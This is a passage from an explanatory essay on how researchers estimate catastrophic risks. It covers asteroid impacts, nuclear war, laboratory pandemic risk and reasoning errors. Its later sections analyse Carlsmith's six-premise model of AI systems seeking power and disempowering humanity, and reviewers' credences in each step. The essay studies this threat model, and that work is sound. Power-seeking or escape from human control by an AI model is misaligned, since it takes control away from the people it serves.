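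| 3 km | about 1 in 10 million |
| 10 km | 1 in 100 million |
| 30 km | about 1 in 1 billion |

Published figures vary by a similar amount. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) uses a 2004 paper by Chapman to derive an annual chance of one in 10 million for an extinction-level impact. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses one in 100 million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of one in a billion for large impacts. A tenfold difference in the threshold diameter would be enough to explain this hundredfold spread.

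Seth Baum writes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that the event happens multiplied by the probability that the harm then exceeds some chosen minimum. Astronomy helps estimate the first probability, but the second depends on how well survivors would cope, which is much harder to study. Beard and colleagues say that Chapman presents a lot of evidence on asteroids and then draws a subjective conclusion, without a specific method to connect the two.

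Even the best estimate in the field includes some judgement, but a sceptic can still accept it for most purposes. Anyone can recount the craters and check the mechanics, and people who disagree about the threshold know exactly what they disagree about. The highest of the three published figures is still only one in 100,000 per century.

Near misses can improve the estimate further. Beard and colleagues give an example in which asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. There is about a two in three chance that a century of observation would include no impact, so an analyst who counted only impacts would probably put the risk too low. But an asteroid is about a hundred times as likely to pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as to hit it, if we ignore the pull of gravity. Astronomers should therefore see about 40 such passes in a century, and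 they can divide that number by a hundred to estimate the rate of impacts per century.

### Near misses and nuclear war

Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for nuclear war. A crisis that passes without a war is a near miss, but we can't use geometry to calculate how many crises to expect for each war.

Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, from 1955 to 2021, without a nuclear war. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of getting through those years without one would be about one in a thousand, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But the chance would be 52% if the annual risk were 1%, and 94% if it were 0.1%, so the record alone hardly helps us choose between those two estimates.

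Hellman began working on the problem in the 2000s because he couldn't find any study that estimated how often nuclear deterrence would fail. He borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from engineering, where analysts break an accident that has never happened into steps, some of which have happened. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft.

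In 2008, Hellman modeled nuclear war as a chain of events in which an initiating event leads to a major crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then to the use of a nuclear weapon, and then to full-scale war. The annual risk is the rate of initiating events multiplied by the probability of each later step given the one before it. He has since merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He counts one such crisis in 66 years, a rate of about 1.5% a year.

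There is far less evidence about the chance that a major crisis ends in nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. Hellman can fairly reply that Bundy and his colleagues did not know at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. But turning those facts into a number still takes judgement. Hellman suggests that the chance of one submarine using its torpedo was around 25%, based on a sample of two officers, one of whom wanted to use it.

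Hellman's own estimate is about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. He reaches it by ruling out 10% as too high, given the peaceful record, and 0.1% as too low. A risk of 0.1% would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before civilisation was in serious danger. He would expect 15 major crises in that time, and he thinks at least one of them would probably lead to nuclear war.

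The argument against 10% is strong, but the argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous each crisis is. The chance that at least one of 15 crises ends in war is 99.8% if Kennedy's lower figure is right and 14% if Bundy's is. It reaches 50% only if each crisis has about a 4.5% chance of ending in war. Someone who thinks that leaders reliably stop short of war can therefore accept all of Hellman's history and still reject his lower bound.

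Other work on close calls suggests that the risk isn't negligible. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' rule and other statistical reasoning to assess three routes to nuclear war over 66 years: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He found an expected probability above 50% for the whole period, equivalent to a constant risk of slightly more than 1% a year. Bennett, in a chapter on historical case studies, is more cautious. He thinks case studies can't provide precise estimates, but that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the risk, since public sources probably miss some.

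The estimate also changes with the news. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk to Russian roulette, with the world pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk would rise from about 1% to 17%. A rise after the invasion is reasonable, but no record of earlier invasions shows that it should be fifteenfold.

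### A fault tree for false alarms

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They call this inadvertent war, as opposed to accidental war, in which a weapon launches or explodes without an order from leaders.

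The tree follows the American warning system and assumes that the Russian one is similar. A sensor first detects a possible missile, and its operators hold a conference to investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor also detects a missile, officers hold a threat assessment, which happened either twice or not at all in a given year. If they are confident the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In a crisis, one unresolved sensor alarm might be enough for them to brief the president.

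If the two countries together have two threat assessments a year, 3% of these reach a leader, and a leader who receives such a warning launches one time in three, the annual risk is 2 × 0.03 × 1/3, or 2%. The number of threat assessments comes from records that are decades old, because the American command that runs the system stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

There is almost no historical record from which to estimate the last number. Barrett and colleagues know of only one occasion on which a leader considered a nuclear response to such a warning. In 1995 Russian systems misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a missile, and Russia did not launch. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every launch probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the cases without a launch. If 1995 is the only case, the resulting distribution has a mean of one in three. An analyst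 who instead gave equal weight to each order of magnitude between 0.1% and 100% would get about 8% from the same case, which would reduce the 2% in the example to 0.5%. The principle of indifference has the same weakness here as it did for Ana and Ben's pandemic.

Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range because they don't claim to know the correct values, and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. Since leaders might never believe an alarm outside a crisis, they also considered two cases, one where leaders could believe an alarm at any time and one where they could believe it only during a crisis.

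| Assumption | Median annual risk | Mean annual risk | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

Rowe and Beard quote the result as a 90% interval from 0.001% to 7% for accidental war, which combines the bottom of one interval with the top of the other. Each interval is already wide, with an upper end 350 times the lower end in the first row and 5,000 times in the second.

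These intervals cover only the uncertainty that Barrett and colleagues put into the model. They warn that some inputs, such as the rate of crises between the two countries, are probably too high, but that the total may still be too low because the tree leaves out many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any particular value.

If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. In the model, this lowers the median annual risk from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% if leaders would launch only in a crisis. People who reject every number in the tree can still accept that more time to decide makes a mistaken launch less likely, so they can share a reason for the policy without agreeing on a probability.

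### Two answers from one model

In 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Some of the most controversial experiments had produced versions of H5N1 bird influenza that spread through the air between ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and estimated the risk of a pandemic in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Fouchier, who worked on such viruses at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, answered them in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

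The two influenza estimates mentioned in the first section both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it then spreads. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the first number from American laboratories that handle select agents, which are pathogens officially listed as dangerous. Workers in high-containment laboratories had four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. (The 2,044 includes laboratories at other containment levels, because nobody had published separate figures.) Their second number, from models of how influenza escapes control, was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

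Fouchier started with the same infection records and the same 5% to 60%, but he reduced both numbers to allow for conditions in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count infections per person with access, for ten people | 3.4 | Same records, 70,000 person-years |
| None of the recorded infections was viral, so assume fewer than one | 4 | Same records |
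| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in studies |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine leaves at most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Ferret experiments |

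The first five adjustments divide the chance of infection by about 2,000, from 0.2% a year to one in a million. The last three divide the chance of onward spread by 20,000, to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Together they divide the risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else far less than once every 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

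No single adjustment explains the gap. The size of the adjustment is best supported by evidence for vaccines and antiviral drugs, but as barriers to infection they account for a factor of only 14. Reduced shedding and quarantine account for a factor of 10,000.

Multiplying the adjustments also assumes that each one works equally well whether or not the others have failed, which is doubtful because quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier says electronic monitoring and inspection make an unnoticed exposure unlikely. But if one infected worker in ten didn't know about the exposure and went home as usual, quarantine would reduce the average risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. Vaccination raises a similar problem. Fouchier uses it once to make infection less likely and again to reduce the virus that an infected worker sheds, although workers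 who become infected despite the vaccine may be the ones it protects least.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) also challenge the use of zero viral infections to estimate risk. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the usual 95% range for its annual rate is 0 to 3/*n*. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that accidental infections have occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report them.

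Fouchier still has a point, because Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves listed vaccination, antiviral drugs and stricter containment in their first paper as reasons their figure might be too high, and they asked others to modify it for particular experiments. A reasonable observer would probably put the risk in a well-run laboratory below 0.01% a year but above Fouchier's estimate. Such an observer would also have no stake in the answer, and people like that are hard to find. Lipsitch and Inglesby called for assessors without a clear personal stake, and Fouchier disclosed that he had funding for this research and was an inventor on an influenza patent.

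### Which record to count

The reference class problem, which Hájek illustrates with a person's chance of living to 80, makes a large practical difference here. The two sides could choose from at least three records of accidental infection in American laboratories.

| Record | Infections | Observation | Rate per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-containment infections with select agents, 2004–2010 | 4 | 70,000 person-years of access | 0.006% |
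| The same, viruses only | 0 | 70,000 person-years of access | between 0 and 0.004% |
| High-containment laboratories of one federal institute, 1982–2003 | 3 | 634,500 hours of work, about 317 full-time years | 0.9% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 160. Much of this may come from how the records measure exposure, since a person can have access to a laboratory and rarely enter it. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer the last row for this reason. Fouchier prefers to count viruses separately because virologists work differently from people who handle bacteria. Both reasons are sensible, but they change the estimate in opposite directions.

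Narrowing the class until it fits the case perfectly leaves too few cases to be useful. A laboratory with ten staff and ten years without an infection has 100 person-years of experience, which is compatible with an infection rate of up to 3% per person per year. Its record therefore can't show that it is safer than the laboratories in the table.

People may also disagree about whether a particular event belongs in the class. Some researchers think that an influenza epidemic in 1977 began with a laboratory accident. Fouchier answers that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had limited containment anyway. Nuclear estimates also depend on which events are counted. Barrett and colleagues treat one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate, counting only the Cuban missile crisis, but they allow for as many as three by including several other military alerts. If leaders would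 launch only in a crisis, the choice between one and three changes the risk roughly threefold.

Conditions change as well. Beard and colleagues note that laboratory safety has generally improved, so old accident records may make the risk look too high. They also cite David Manheim's argument that air travel, crowded cities and factory farms may make pandemics more likely than in the past. Asteroid researchers largely avoid this problem because the physics of impacts doesn't change, so they have good reason to count ancient craters alongside recent ones.

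### Disasters that leave no one to record them

Historical records also leave out any disaster that would have prevented people from compiling them, a gap researchers call the anthropic shadow. People who survive to study the records will find no such disaster in them, however likely one was.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 10% risk of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each have a 0.1% risk. After ten centuries, about 349 of the high-risk planets and 990 of the low-risk ones would still be inhabited. Historians on all of these surviving planets would find no extinction in their records. If they concluded from this that extinction must be rare, those on the 349 high-risk planets would be badly wrong.

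How much historians should learn from their own survival is debatable. Suppose a historian starts by giving the two kinds of planet even odds. If she regards herself as a random survivor, she should raise her probability that her planet is the safe kind to 74%, because 990 of the 1,339 surviving planets are safe. If she thinks that a historian was bound to find a perfect record on either kind of planet, she learns nothing from it and stays at 50%. She can't determine from the historical record which way of reasoning is right, so two people who share all their data may still draw different conclusions.

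The anthropic shadow matters most for events that would have killed everyone or stopped humans from evolving. It matters less for nuclear war, which some people would probably survive and record, and hardly at all for laboratory infections. Asteroid researchers can also study craters on the Moon, where impacts didn't threaten life on Earth. Beard and colleagues report that Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the shadow in their work on the dangers of particle physics experiments, but that most other estimates ignore it. Manheim found that it adds significant uncertainty to estimates of natural pandemics.

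### When the argument itself is wrong

Even an analyst with a good record may make a mistake in using it. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it is really the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

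Ord and colleagues' example is close to Bostrom's in the first section. A report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Its argument has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. The second part of the formula is therefore 0.001 × 0.001, and the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

An error rate of 0.1% isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also separate three ways for an argument to fail: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may get the calculation wrong. In a prediction of an asteroid's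 path, the theory is the law of gravity, and the model includes assumptions about the asteroid's position, speed and mass. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the chances that its theory, model and calculation are each sound.

Arithmetic mistakes alone can be a serious problem. Hospitals get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Ord and colleagues suggest that risk analysts make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations, which would give a paper with a hundred calculations about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 paper seems to contain one. They give 2 million as the lowest death toll from an escaped virus, but their inputs (7 billion people, 24% of them infected, 1% of those dying) multiply to about 17 million. The mistake doesn't affect their estimate of the probability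 of a pandemic.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when a report gives one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for moderate risks such as Hellman's 1% a year. It might change 10% to 10.001%.

Another objection is that no argument can remove the chance of error. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% when both are flawed, this possibility adds one in a billion to the overall probability of catastrophe.

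The more serious difficulty is that someone still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. In the example, a reader who puts this chance at 10% instead of 0.1% gets a total of one in 10,000, while one who puts it at one in a million gets two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is usually even harder to evaluate than the chance of a flaw. Their formula shows that the report's figure can't be accepted as it stands, but it doesn't provide a replacement that everyone must accept.

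Allowing for the chance of being wrong can still bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose one person is 99% sure that Fouchier's argument is sound and thinks that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01% a year applies if it isn't. That person's total is about one in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's upper figure. A second person, who is 99% sure that 0.01% is right and otherwise trusts Fouchier, gets about one in 10,000. This shrinks the disagreement from a factor of tens of millions to a factor of a hundred, which is still as large as the gap between Ana and Ben.

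The formula most undermines extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for disasters from physics experiments. If the argument behind such a figure has even a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total probability can be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed is below 10⁻³⁷.

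### The methods researchers use

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that estimate the likelihood of existential hazards. They found that 45% relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or of other people, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. This group included every source on the threat from AI. Yampolskiy had extrapolated from past AI failures but didn't turn the trend into a probability.

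The review rates each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness of results, and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group can use it. The ratings below, for methods based on argument, records or models, are informal judgements by Beard and colleagues.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as inferring humanity's future from its present place in history | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
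| Simple models and extrapolation from records | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees to causes that affect one another | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as those of the climate | High | High | High | Very low |

In his reply, Baum pointed out that the methods in the table that produce better results are harder to use. He wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that "there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis". He also noted that most of the reviewed studies estimate the chance of an event such as a nuclear war, not the chance that civilisation would then collapse, so they don't measure existential risk as Beard and colleagues define it. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and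 accessibility but thought that researchers could easily improve both.

The trade-off means that a small group with little data can't get a trustworthy estimate just by choosing a better technique. For example, a Bayesian network can represent the link between an unnoticed exposure and a failed quarantine, but the modeller has to supply the probability of each failure given the others, relying on judgement where no record provides it.

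Baum also questioned whether analysts always need a number. He argued that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the figure it produces. For example, *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes the scenarios in which such a war could begin but gives no probability, because that would have required more detailed analysis than one paper could provide.

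## Estimates built from an argument in steps

Analysts can also divide a catastrophe into steps when no record supplies a probability for any of them. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree multiplied rates of false alarms that somebody had once counted. In a decomposed argument, the steps are premises and each number is someone's credence. If the catastrophe requires every premise to be true, its probability is:

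P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

"Given" means that the person supposes the earlier premises are true. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so anyone with coherent credences who accepts all the numbers must also accept the product. Two people who reach different products must disagree about at least one step, and they can find out which.

### Carlsmith's six premises

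The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith asks whether people will lose control of AI systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed. His premises all concern the period up to 2070.

| Step | Premise | Credence, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what would follow from gaining power over people | 65% |
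| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Alignment | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Harm | Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
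| Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

Carlsmith gives reasons at every step. For disempowerment, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control, and that people might respond in time. But he also notes that a world that had already let such damage happen would be in serious trouble. A reader can check and follow these reasons, but they don't support 40% over 20% or 70%. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he put low and then high numbers into every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

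### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers gave their own answers, and ten of them fit the table below. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked similar questions of a group of superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong record on short-range questions about world events. All figures are percentages. The last column shows each person's overall estimate, which isn't always the product of their estimates for the steps.

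| | Capability | Incentives | Alignment | Harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
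| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, merged some of the steps and put the overall probability above 77%. Another reviewer, who was anonymous, put it below 0.001%.

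The philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo are furthest apart in the table. Their products differ by a factor of about two million, though they almost agree about capability. Most of the gap comes from alignment, where they differ by a factor of 750, and disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of 190. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose its power permanently.

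If Thorstad is excluded, no step stands out so clearly. The other reviewers in the table differ by factors of roughly five to ten on capability, alignment, harm and disempowerment, and by a factor of two or less on incentives and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Differences of this size can still multiply into a very large gap. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Kokotajlo differ by factors of 2.6, 1.1, 5, 1.8, 3.2 and 1.3 on the six steps. None of these differences would be surprising between two well-informed people, but together they amount to a factor of about 107, as large a gap as the one between Ana and Ben.

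Suppose Ana gives a probability of 40% to each of six steps and Ben gives 80%. Multiplying the steps together gives 0.4% for Ana and 26% for Ben, so a factor of two at each step becomes a factor of 64 in the product. The differences would have cancelled if Ana had given the higher probability at three steps and Ben at the other three. Kokotajlo's probabilities are higher than Garfinkel's at all six steps, so their differences don't cancel.

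Differences over individual steps sometimes cancel, so people who disagree can seem to agree if only their totals are compared. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the anonymous reviewer in the table both gave about 2% overall. Wallace thought such systems were very unlikely by 2070 but would almost certainly cause great harm if people built unsafe ones and found them attractive. The anonymous reviewer thought nearly the opposite.

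A decomposition therefore lets people accept the same list of premises, find the step they disagree on, and spend their time on it, which a single number does not. The probability each person gives a step is still private, in the sense that they can describe their reasons for it but can't derive it from them. Even the list may not be fully shared. Carlsmith says that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about one may not have the same thing in mind.

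### What has happened to the capability premise

The figures in the table are now out of date. By December 2026, AI systems were working as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Companies were building and selling these agents as fast as they could, which also bears out the premise about incentives. People can still argue about how well the systems understand what they would gain from power over humans, but a credence of 10% or 25% in the capability premise no longer looks reasonable.

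Suppose we set the probabilities for capability and incentives to 100% and leave the other numbers unchanged. Carlsmith's product rises from 5% to 10%, and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.7%. Wallace's rises from 2% to 21% if we treat his missing last step as certain, while the anonymous reviewer's rises only to 5%, so two people who seemed to agree now differ by a factor of four. These are not the reviewers' current views. Someone who learned that capable systems had arrived decades early would probably change the later numbers too, for instance because there had been less time to work on alignment.

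Events have almost settled two of the six premises, and the gap between Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's estimates shrinks from a factor of 107 to a factor of 37. Most of the disagreement remains because it was mainly about alignment, harm and disempowerment.

### Long chains and missing routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of human extinction from AI, calls one objection to this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises drives the product down regardless of the truth. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than about 73% from three premises, 53% from six or 28% from twelve.

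Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because he had made his numbers consistent across the versions and was by then used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that people who forecast the conclusion directly may make the opposite mistake, overlooking that some events need many things to happen. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem.

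The chain can also omit ways of reaching the same outcome. Companies might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that work as intended.

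Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that asking how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe biases people towards low estimates. He thinks they should also ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly thinks that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

This choice can greatly change the estimate. If catastrophe requires four things to happen, a cautious person who never gives any premise more than 80% can report a risk of at most 41%. If survival requires four things to happen, the same person's chance of survival is at most 41%, so the risk is at least 59%. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument in positive terms, but this doesn't answer Lifland's objection, because in the positive version readers only estimate the probability that each original premise is false.

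People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe or survival would require more conditions to hold at once. The answer depends, for example, on whether one uncontrolled system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, or whether other systems and institutions could contain it. The list of premises is therefore not neutral, and people who disagree about how failures spread may reject it before anyone proposes a probability.

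### Supposing that the earlier steps are true

The formula uses conditional probabilities, which are hard to estimate. To estimate the probability of disempowerment, a person has to picture a world in which companies have already deployed power-seeking systems and lost a trillion dollars to them, and then judge how well people would cope. Someone who pictures today's world instead will usually give too low a probability.

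A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose controlling AI is either hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, or easy, in which case each has a 10% chance, and we give the two cases even odds. Each step taken alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%. The correct product is 27%, which is 17 times as high.

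The election forecaster Nate Silver seems to have made this mistake in 2015. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes how he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. Silver later accepted that 2% was much too low, although one surprising result can't show that by itself. titotal suspects that Silver treated the stages as unrelated, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones. titotal still defends dividing predictions into stages, because long campaigns do defeat most outsiders.

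In *What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk*, Marco Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. Grossi argues that the structural relationships between the layers make a catastrophe more probable than it first seems, even for someone who has no more reason to expect one outcome than another.

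We can look for this error by asking people to estimate the steps and the total separately. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he listed the multiple-stage fallacy among his worries. The superforecasters' combined answers multiply to 0.2%, against an overall estimate of 1%, though some of that difference may come from combining their answers separately for each question. In both cases the total is higher than the product, as we would expect if people condition too little or have other routes in mind. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the total is any better than the steps.

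### Uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith can write 40% and still not be surprised to learn that 20% was a better answer. Multiplying six single numbers hides this uncertainty. Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tried to account for it with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps to ask about catastrophe at any time after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. When he asked directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%.

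He then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His central estimate was 1.6%.

The figure is low because one sceptical answer reduces the product by a much larger factor than one confident answer can increase it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% divides that result by six, while changing one to 100% multiplies it by only 1.7.

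Critics objected to how Bates averaged the 5,000 products. He used the geometric mean of the odds, a rule for combining opinions that a later section compares with others. But if the products describe worlds we might be living in, as he says, the ordinary mean gives the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we face a 1% or a 49% risk. Over many repetitions, the disaster would happen 25% of the time, but Bates's rule gives about 9%. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 products is 9.7%, six times his central estimate.

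Bates replied that he only weakly preferred his kind of average and cared more about the whole distribution. However, the distribution also has a problem, because it mixes different people's answers. Mixing makes the answers at different steps independent, when an optimist about one step tends to be an optimist about the next. If we draw each step at random from Ana's 40% and Ben's 80%, the average product is 4.7%, whereas the average of their own two products is 13.3%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%. He thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude.

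His result also depends on a few very low answers. When he removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his central estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The same survey can support 1.6%, 7%, 9.7%, 17.3% or 18.7%, depending on the method of analysis. Bates was right that a single product hides a wide spread. But his survey doesn't establish his headline claim that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. It shows only that about half the random combinations of his respondents' opinions fell below 3%.

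### Finding the steps in ordinary arguments

Few people write out their premises as Carlsmith did. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the steps of people's arguments in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and writers talk at length, often about AI.

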